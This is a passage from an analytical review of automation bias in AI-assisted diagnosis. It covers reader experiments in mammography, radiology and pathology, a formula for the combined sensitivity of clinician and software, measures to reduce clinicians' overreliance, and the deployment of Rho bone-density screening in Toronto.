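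Taib and colleagues infer that readers missed the cancers because they searched less. The breast radiologist Pesapane agrees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the visual search "contracted". But a 6% drop in the number of pauses seems too small to explain why the typical reader missed almost half the cancers she had found before. It could explain this only if the pauses she left out were very often the ones on the cancer, and an average for the whole image cannot show whether they were.

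Many readers may instead have seen the suspicious area and decided not to recall the woman because the AI had not marked it. An experiment on chest X-rays supports this explanation. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists looking for lung cancer missed 2.7% of abnormal cases without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, depending on the experimental condition. A slightly hastier search is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so some of the radiologists probably saw the abnormality and deferred to the AI.

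These radiologists also followed the AI's false alarms. Their false positive rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The two experiments' results therefore differ on false alarms, but in both, readers missed far more disease when the AI had missed it.

### An artificial set of cases

Two-thirds of the women in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases. Neither figure is typical of ordinary screening. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search, said that about 0.4% of a North American screening population has breast cancer.

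Readers' overall performance on such a set is therefore a poor guide to practice. The fall on missed cancers is more informative because it covers only cases where the AI has failed, however rare those are. It could still be larger or smaller in a real clinic. Wolfe notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which suggests that readers in real screening might overlook more of the unmarked cancers. They would also see the AI fail far less often than the ten readers did, so they would have less reason to doubt it.

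Taib and colleagues mention that their readers had little experience with AI. More practice might teach readers where the software is weak, but only if they found out about its misses. Clauser, however, worries that radiologists who are used to an accurate system might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

### An older experiment with unmarked cancers

Researchers in London had seen a similar pattern two decades earlier with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed a British trial in which CAD had made no significant difference to readers' average sensitivity or specificity. The trial contained too few cancers that CAD had missed to show how readers responded to those failures,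 so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers, marking nothing in nine cases and only the wrong places in the other 11.

Twenty readers interpreted the set with CAD. Their average sensitivity was only 52%, so Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without CAD. The table gives the share of cancers the readers recalled.

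| Type of cancer | With CAD | Without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| CAD marked only the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| CAD marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% | −25 points |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer cancers of every type, including those that CAD had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women. Some of the drop in recall of cancers that CAD missed may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Differences between the two groups could explain this reluctance, because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

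Such a difference does not easily explain why the gap was almost three times as large for unmarked cancers as for correctly marked ones. Case difficulty does not explain it either, since both groups read the same images. Six of the cancers, four of them unmarked, were probably invisible on the mammograms. When these six are excluded, readers recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, a gap of 21 percentage points.

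Alberdi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. Readers may have ended their search early when they saw no marks, or they may have found an ambiguous area and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Karraz and Shahin later called the second response "AI omission trust". It is partly reasonable, because an earlier evaluation had found that this CAD system placed an average of two marks per case, so an image without any marks stood out.

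Ten of the 20 readers who used CAD later answered a questionnaire comparing the new cases with those in the trial. CAD had missed about 30% of the cancers in the trial and 67% in the new set, yet four readers thought the proportion was the same. Five found the marks more useful than before, even though CAD had missed a larger share of the cancers, because there were fewer distracting marks.

### When AI raises average accuracy

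In July 2025, a year before the full paper by Taib and colleagues, *Radiology* published a similar experiment with a more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues asked 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions to read, with and without AI, mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The AI software was ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara.

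| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The changes in AUC and in the two gaze measures were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could have been due to chance. With AI, radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast but spent longer looking at the cancers. Gommers explains in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score made them look again.

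Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient if the AI has marked the right places, but it makes the radiologist less likely to find by chance a cancer the AI has missed. A summary of the study, *Sharper Screening*, reassuringly reports that radiologists, who could switch the AI's marks on when they wanted, tended to cover more of the breast before doing so than afterwards. Researchers also sorted missed cancers by whether the radiologist had never looked at the cancer, had looked without recognising it, or had examined it and dismissed it. None of these errors became significantly more or less common with AI.

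The improvement could hide a large loss on the cancers the AI missed, because there were probably few of them in this set. Wolfe observed in an editorial that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists who used it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. If the AI missed seven of the 75 cancers, and radiologists lost 32 points of sensitivity on those seven, as the readers did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, a gain of between nine and ten points on the other 68 would be enough to produce the observed overall rise from 81.7% to 87.2%.

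Pesapane contrasts the experiment by Taib and colleagues with a study published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of specialists. He attributes the difference to the human reader. Readers may well matter, but the choice of cases alone could explain the difference, because the AI missed 35% of the cancers in the set used by Taib and colleagues.

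AI does not always raise average sensitivity, either. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

### The sensitivity of clinician and machine together

Alberdi and colleagues treat the clinician and the machine as two components of one system, much as engineers do when they calculate how often a piece of equipment will fail. This makes it possible to work out when a machine that causes automation bias still improves detection. Let s be the machine's sensitivity, h₁ the share of flagged disease that the clinician detects, and h₀ the share of unflagged disease that she detects. Then:

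Combined sensitivity = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₀

The first term counts the people with the disease whom both the machine and the clinician find. The second counts those whom the clinician finds although the machine missed them. If the machine has no influence on her, h₁ and h₀ are simply the shares she would find on her own. Once she starts to rely on it, h₁ usually rises and h₀ falls. The combination comes out ahead of the clinician alone if:

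Gain in h₁ > loss in h₀ × (1 − s) ÷ s

For example, if a machine has a sensitivity of 85% and the clinician's detection of the cancers it misses falls by 32 points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, her detection of flagged cancers must rise by more than 32 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.6 points, for her overall sensitivity to improve. If she would find 85% of the flagged cancers and 71% of the unflagged ones without the machine, her overall sensitivity without it is 82.9%. With the 32-point loss on unflagged cancers, a gain of five points on flagged ones would lower her overall sensitivity slightly, to 82.4%, while a gain of six points would raise it to 83.2%.

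The required gain depends heavily on how often the machine misses.

| Machine's sensitivity | Gain needed on flagged disease to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points |
| 85% | 5.6 points |
| 65% | 17.2 points |
| 45% | 39.1 points |

Some gains on flagged disease are large. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, eight of 18 radiologists would have recalled one cancer unaided, and 15 of 18 would have when the AI marked it. Across all cancers in the experiment, sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%. But a clinician who already finds 96% of flagged disease cannot gain 5.6 points, so the same machine might help a weak reader and harm a strong one. This may be why CAD made no average difference in the British trial. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the trial found that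 CAD helped or harmed depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

A pathology experiment provides enough detail to put real counts into the formula. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of tissue from the larynx with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The slides included 39 invasive cancers. Back-calculation from the published results gives the following figures for the readings with AI:

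| | Slides | Readings | Cancers the pathologists recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recognised the cancer | 33 | 264 | about 94% |
| AI missed the cancer | 6 | 48 | about 60% |
| All cancers | 39 | 312 | 88.8% |

Here s is 33 ÷ 39, or 85%, so the formula gives 0.85 × 94% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 89%. The pathologists recognised 82.7% of the cancers without AI, so they did better with it overall, even though they missed 40% of the cancers that the AI missed.

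The AI seems to have caused only a few of those misses. The pathologist and the AI were both wrong in 19 readings, and in five of these the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. The net loss on these slides was therefore at most about ten points, well below the 32 points in the mammography experiment. Six slides are too few for a firm comparison, but the form of the output may have limited the loss. The AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence score for every slide, and the score was low for all six missed cancers. The less experienced pathologists nevertheless followed its wrong diagnoses.

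The formula treats the clinician's loss as independent of the machine's sensitivity, although Bernstein and colleagues expect radiologists to follow an AI more readily if they think it is accurate. A machine with a sensitivity of 95% might therefore cause a loss of 60 points on the few cases it misses. A gain of just over three points on flagged disease would still make up for it. But if the machine's sensitivity later dropped to 80% and clinicians went on trusting it as before, they would need a gain of 15 points. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a clinician and machine that together detect more disease may still send too many healthy people for tests.

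### Experience, false alarms and explicit advice

Several experiments cited as evidence of automation bias mainly tested false alarms or mixed them with misses. The best known is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

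| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would lead to commission errors.

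*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) set out to test the effect of false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, half of which contained at least one false AI finding. The inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the locations of the false findings in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only seven with it. Among the very experienced radiologists, the number stayed at 19. Overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with AI, but the researchers did not select any scans on the basis that the AI had missed an aneurysm.

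Many of the radiologists said they assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The radiologists also read faster with AI, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179 without it.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures on X-rays of the arm and hand. They gave their own answer first, then saw a map of the areas the AI had used, and finally its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers, but these figures include both missed fractures and false alarms. On examinations that did show a fracture, qualified radiographers' accuracy rose by 16.4 points and students'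 fell by 3.4, whether the AI was right or wrong. The effect of the AI missing a fracture could therefore be larger or smaller than any of these figures. Many participants also viewed the images on their phones, which makes the results less relevant to hospitals.

Experience seems to protect clinicians against false alarms, at least in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but it is less clear that it protects them against misses. The readers studied by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience and still lost 32 points on the cancers the AI missed. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives an experienced reader no specific finding to examine and reject. The pathology experiment suggests that specialists resist some wrong diagnoses of cancer slides, but the AI in that experiment always named a diagnosis they could dispute.

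Clinicians do not always defer to explicit advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports an Italian experiment in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines second readers' decisions on mammograms after a first opinion from either a human or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. But final accuracy was lower with an AI first opinion (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

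### From finding a lesion to accepting a number

Clinicians did not judge bone density results in any of these experiments. How well the findings apply to osteoporosis depends on what information the clinician has.

In osteoporosis, the closest match to these experiments is a radiologist reading a CT scan that bone software has also analysed. A collapsed vertebra is visible on the image, much as a breast cancer is, and the radiologist may stop looking or dismiss the deformity if the software raises no alert. But she is usually reading the scan for another reason, and radiologists overlook many collapsed vertebrae even without software. If she would notice only 30% of them on her own, automation bias can lower her detection rate by at most 30 percentage points.

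The same limit applies to opportunistic screening for low bone density. If doctors without software assess only 20% of patients, relying completely on Rho can lower the assessment rate among the people it misses by at most 20 percentage points. Rho's sensitivity is 45%, so by the formula, doctors would assess as many people with low bone density as before if they assessed just under 45% of those it flags.

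A specialist interpreting a DXA scan always receives a result, much as the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw a suggested category for every mammogram. She can check the image for bony spurs or a misplaced measuring box, just as they could examine the mammogram. But a number may be harder to overrule than a category. A radiologist can judge whether a lump looks malignant, but nobody can see from a scan that the density is 0.750 g/cm² and not 0.795. To overrule the number, the specialist has to notice a cause of error and decide that it is serious enough to invalidate the measurement.

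A family doctor who receives only a T-score has no image to search, so the eye-tracking results barely apply to her. The evidence about decisions is more relevant. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists probably dismissed findings they could see because the AI reported nothing. A normal spine score might likewise lead a family doctor to drop a well-founded suspicion about a patient who takes steroids and has lost height. Without such signs, she would have had no suspicion to drop, so most of the harm from automation bias should fall on patients whose history contradicts a reassuring result.

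The high share of diseased cases in reader studies is less of a problem for osteoporosis than for breast cancer. Osteoporosis is so common among older women that a test set in which a quarter of the patients had it would be close to what a doctor sees in practice.

Researchers could test family doctors with written cases. Each doctor would read a patient's history and note what she would do next. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would then receive a falsely normal spine score, and the other half would learn that the spine scan had failed for technical reasons. If fewer doctors in the first group then requested spine images, the difference would measure how much the false score had reassured them. The cases would also need to include patients whose normal scores were correct, to show how many unnecessary images the more suspicious doctors would order.

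## Experiments on reducing reliance

In the mammography and chest X-ray experiments, readers using the machine missed disease that they had found without it. A different way of working with the machine might therefore help them keep finding it. Researchers have tried having people judge the case before seeing the machine's output, explaining that output, and displaying the machine's confidence. Other proposals are to train users or lower the alert threshold. Few of the experiments report missed disease separately from false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much each measure helps when the machine misses disease.

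### Judging the case first

A clinician who has to answer before seeing the machine's result must examine the case herself. If the result differs from her answer, she has a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people recruited online, using meals instead of patients. Participants looked at photographs of food and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one, much as detection software can miss a cancer and mark the wrong spot. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

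| Participants who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI overlooked it | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delays recovered just under half of what participants had lost by following a wrong suggestion, and did not reduce overall accuracy. Answering before seeing the suggestion worked no better than waiting for it or clicking to see it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions, so doctors might resist such a rule if their hospital introduced one.

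Tests on medical decisions have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first round of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened, while the other half classified each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

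In the last round, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap in that round alone could be due to chance (p is about 0.09, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations), so it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when asked directly.

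Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI. An AI that is wrong every time is an extreme case, and the results combine missed murmurs with false alarms. But another experiment had a similar result. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatry.

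A stricter arrangement has the human and the AI give their opinions independently and sends disagreements to another reader, so that no one can discard a correct answer unnoticed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the back of the eye. The arrangement took much less human reading time than using two human readers, and its accuracy was comparable in some settings. It can't catch disease that both the human and the AI miss, because only disagreements go to another reader.

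Reading an image before seeing the AI's marks is workable in ordinary screening. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, reports that readers in MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in breast screening, looked at each mammogram without the marks and then with them. But the trial compared a whole AI-supported procedure with ordinary double reading, so it cannot show what reading first contributed.

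The main drawback of independent reading is the time it takes. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that it reduces the efficiency that AI could offer. In the invented example of 10,000 women, a radiologist who read every X-ray first would catch 100 of the 400 cases that the software missed. At half a minute per image, roughly what the breast radiologists took in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, she would spend 83 hours reading, or 50 minutes for each of those 100 cases. The extra time would be less if she had to open the images anyway for the reason the doctor ordered them. She would also catch fewer of the missed cases if she changed her mind as readily as the participants who listened to heart sounds.

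Radiologists may benefit legally from reading a scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues described an invented lawsuit to 282 mock jurors. A radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When he had read it twice, 52.9% did. The experiment measured whom people blame, and no radiologist read a scan. It also did not cover disease that the AI misses. Bernstein told AJMC (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that reading twice takes longer and that the effect of workflow on diagnosis needs more research.

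### Explanations and heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. If the software diagnoses pneumonia but the map highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor can see that something has gone wrong.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 *JAMA* experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with a deliberately biased model, and it was 63.9% when the model's output came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures cover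 wrong diagnoses of every kind, so they do not show how accurate clinicians were when the model missed a disease.

Explanations add little to a good model's predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map explaining it. The further gain could be due to chance.

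Wider reviews report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the features made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

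*AI Watchdog* reports five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A radiologist can check a marked lump at a glance, but to check that a mammogram contains no cancer, she has to search the whole image, which is as much work as reading it without AI.

Software also has little to display when it finds nothing. A map of the evidence for a collapsed vertebra, for example, may then be blank, and a blank map looks the same whether the spine is healthy or the software has missed a fracture.

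Marking the positive cases may still help indirectly. In the chest X-ray experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the AI labeled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". When radiologists saw only this label, they missed 33.0% of the cancers that the AI had wrongly labeled normal. They missed 20.7% when the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on the X-rays it flagged, even though the cancers it had labeled normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on flagged X-rays, which left them more attention for the rest.

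This is one of the few direct results on disease that a machine missed, but it is fragile. The analysis covered five radiologists and four such cancers, so the difference amounts to two or three readings out of 20. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 90 X-rays three times. Practice could account for some of the improvement, even though the sessions were almost four months apart on average.

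In the same experiment, researchers told radiologists that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file. The radiologists then missed the four cancers 26.7% of the time instead of 33.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, deleting results would be a poor safeguard against false negatives, because a hospital needs those records to find out later what the software did.

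### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help the clinician judge when to be sceptical. In the meal experiment, one group saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and participants who saw only the explanation. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that less experienced pathologists still accepted wrong diagnoses when the scores were low.

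Hospitals can also use an AI's uncertainty to decide who reads an image. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that Verboom and colleagues combined AI with radiologists in a strategy that cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many women they recalled or how many cancers they found. However, the mammograms that the AI was uncertain about were also harder for the radiologists, who made more mistakes on them.

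A score would be most useful for the bone density results that clinicians never see. Suppose a program estimates a T-score of −0.8 and its estimates are usually within 0.6 of the DXA result. A doctor who saw both the estimate and its margin of error would know that the patient might well have low density. If the program alerts her only when its estimate is below −1, she sees neither. To show her both, the program would have to send a report for every patient, and doctors would have to read those reports.

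Even a confidence score on every report would not reveal all errors. If a new X-ray machine made every bone look slightly denser, the program's estimates could be wrong while its confidence scores stayed the same.

### Warnings and training

Conti and colleagues propose training programmes to make radiologists aware of automation bias, but there is little direct evidence that such training works. Research on diagnosis without AI gives some reason to doubt it. In studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite, measures that interrupted doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

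In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast imaging cases, and the more senior ones resisted automation bias much better (odds ratio 0.09). This does not show that a course or a warning would have the same effect, because senior residents also have more years of practice and more general knowledge, though comparisons of junior and senior doctors are sometimes offered as evidence for training.

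A warning might do more if it gave the miss rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier mock-juror experiment in which both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when told the AI's false omission rate. This experiment with lay people did not test whether knowing the rate would make a radiologist search an unflagged scan more carefully, and a low rate could have the opposite effect. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the reported accuracy of 96% made their participants trust the AI too much.

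### Moving the alert threshold

Lowering the threshold changes the software rather than how clinicians use it. The software flags more people and misses fewer cases, so fewer false negatives can wrongly reassure a clinician.

Lowering the threshold for a positive result finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on mammography software that sorts women by risk. If only the highest category counts as positive, the software finds 74.4% of cancers and flags 14.0% of women. If the intermediate category counts too, it finds 94.0% of cancers and flags 41.8% of women. Radiologists found 88.6% of cancers and recalled 7.2% of women.

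This trade-off looks much better when the disease is common. The table shows the effect of the same change in threshold on 1,000 women in breast screening, 7.6 of whom have cancer, and on 1,000 women aged 65 or over, 271 of whom have osteoporosis. The comparison assumes bone software could achieve the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Effect of the lower threshold per 1,000 women | Breast cancer | Osteoporosis |
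|---|---|---|
| Extra cases the software finds | 1.5 | 53 |
| Extra false alarms | 277 | 203 |
| False alarms per extra case | about 185 | about 4 |

A false alarm for osteoporosis also usually leads only to a painless DXA scan, though a clinic would need room for about 250 more scans. In the Toronto test of Rho, where most patients had low bone density, the looser threshold did even better, adding about one false alarm for every five additional cases it found.

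The threshold matters most when software decides which images a human reads. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. A program called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score. The simulation removed every mammogram at or below a chosen score from the radiologists' queue and counted the cancers among those removed.

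Radiologists had missed some of these cancers in practice, so removing those from the queue changes nothing. Radiologists might also do better on the remaining mammograms, because they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer. Bernstein and colleagues assumed, purely for illustration, that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had originally missed among these mammograms.

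| | Cut-off score 0.05 | Cut-off score 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms no radiologist reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among the rest | 129 | 66 |
| Net extra missed cancers, if radiologists now find 30% of those | none | 121 |

The cut-off of 0.20 gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity by a standard statistical criterion, but it is hard to defend as a way to avoid missed cancers. Even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had originally overlooked, there would still be 75 more missed cancers than before. At 0.05, they would need to find about 23% of the 129 to keep the number of missed cancers from rising. If they found only 10%, 17 more women would have a missed cancer. No radiologist read images in this simulation, and Bernstein and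 colleagues call for reader experiments to measure the percentage radiologists would actually find.

A lower threshold does not help the people whom the software still misses. It could leave them slightly worse off if clinicians came to trust the absence of an alert more because it was more often right.

### When the clinician has nothing to see

Reading a scan before seeing the software's result helps only if the clinician can find evidence of her own. A radiologist reading a CT scan may notice a collapsed vertebra, but she cannot tell by eye that a normally shaped vertebra has lost a quarter of its mineral. If she records "no sign of osteoporosis" for such a patient and the software then raises no alert, both results are wrong, but because they agree she may well be more confident than if she had relied on either one alone.

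A family doctor who writes down a risk estimate before opening the scan report faces the same limit. The estimate may help if the patient's history contradicts a "normal" result. But for a patient with no risk factors, she would write "low risk", and a false negative would seem to confirm it.

When these measures work, they prevent some missed cases but don't show how many remain. Women whom both the clinician and the software missed go home reassured, and nobody learns of the mistake unless the women get a better test.

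## Evidence from screening programmes in use

Hospitals that use bone density software have screened many thousands of patients, but nearly all of these hospitals gave DXA only to people the software had flagged. Verification bias therefore affects any estimate of missed disease based on their results, just as it affects any hospital's own records. Breast screening programmes can estimate missed cancers more reliably because they can use cancer registries to identify women who developed cancer after a clear mammogram.

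### Rho in Toronto hospitals

Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto asked outpatients aged 50 or over who were waiting for an X-ray whether Rho could also analyse the image. If Rho found signs of low bone density, the radiologist could mention this in the report, and the family doctor could then order DXA. Henderson reports in the 2024 meeting bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that Rho flagged 589 of 985 people and that 130 of them had DXA.

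The bulletin's figures are inconsistent. It states that Rho flagged 80% of 563 women and 48% of 422 men, which would be about 653 people instead of 589. AuntMinnie's *AI x-ray tool improves screening for osteoporosis*, which covers the same talk, gives 452 flagged women and 201 flagged men, or 653 of 1,142 people screened. The bulletin's percentages therefore seem to be the numbers of women and men flagged in this larger group divided by the numbers of women and men in the smaller group of 985. If so, they are too high, and the overall share flagged was 57% to 60%.

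On either count, only about one in five flagged people had DXA. According to AuntMinnie, radiologists passed on Rho's finding in 80% of their reports, so most of the drop-off came between the report and the scan. AuntMinnie's account lists 124 people as having had DXA, of whom 63 had a moderate or high risk of fracture. Two-thirds of the flagged patients had never discussed osteoporosis with their doctor, so Rho probably led to a diagnosis that some of them would not otherwise have had.

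Neither account mentions DXA scans of unflagged patients. The study's public registration, 16 Bit's *Clinical Deployment and Validation of Rho*, describes a single group of patients, all screened with Rho. For the main result, 16 Bit chose positive predictive value, which can be calculated without scanning unflagged patients.

The Sunnybrook figures are therefore consistent with very different miss rates. Suppose nine in ten of the 589 flagged people (530) had low bone density. If 10% of the 396 unflagged people also had it, Rho missed 40 people and its sensitivity was 93%. If 40% of them had it, Rho missed 158 and its sensitivity was 77%. In either case, the hospital would have seen the same results from the same 130 scans.

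The registration also lists Rho's effect on DXA referrals as one of the study's aims, but a study with only one group cannot show whether Rho changed referrals. Some flagged patients might have had DXA anyway, and doctors might have ordered fewer scans for unflagged patients than before. To find out, 16 Bit would have needed similar patients whose doctors did not have Rho.

A second Toronto project was much larger. *16 Bit evaluates its osteoporosis system at UHN* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2025), which reads like a company announcement, reports that Rho analysed X-rays from more than 10,000 University Health Network patients over eight months and flagged more than 7,000 of them. DXA confirmed "the disease" in 280 (89.2%) of the 314 flagged patients who had the scan. The article does not specify whether "the disease" meant osteoporosis or any low bone density.

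The article bases its claim of remarkable accuracy on these 314 patients, who were fewer than one in 20 of the people Rho flagged. It describes them as "suspected to have low bone density", but that is true of everyone Rho flags, so somebody must have selected them by a further criterion. If doctors chose the patients who looked most fragile, the figure for all 7,000 flagged patients would be lower than 89.2%. If it was 89.2% for all of them, about 6,000 people with the disease were flagged but not scanned during the project. That would probably be more than Rho missed, since it left only about 3,000 people unflagged.

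Rho flagged a large share of patients in both hospitals. During the first month at Sunnybrook, it flagged 370 of 567, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI-driven screener identifies risk of osteoporosis* (2023). The stricter American version flagged far fewer in the American test sets, about 30% in the example based on OneMedNet's records. The Canadian hospitals are therefore probably missing a smaller share of affected patients, but nobody has measured that share there.

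### A randomised trial in Taiwan

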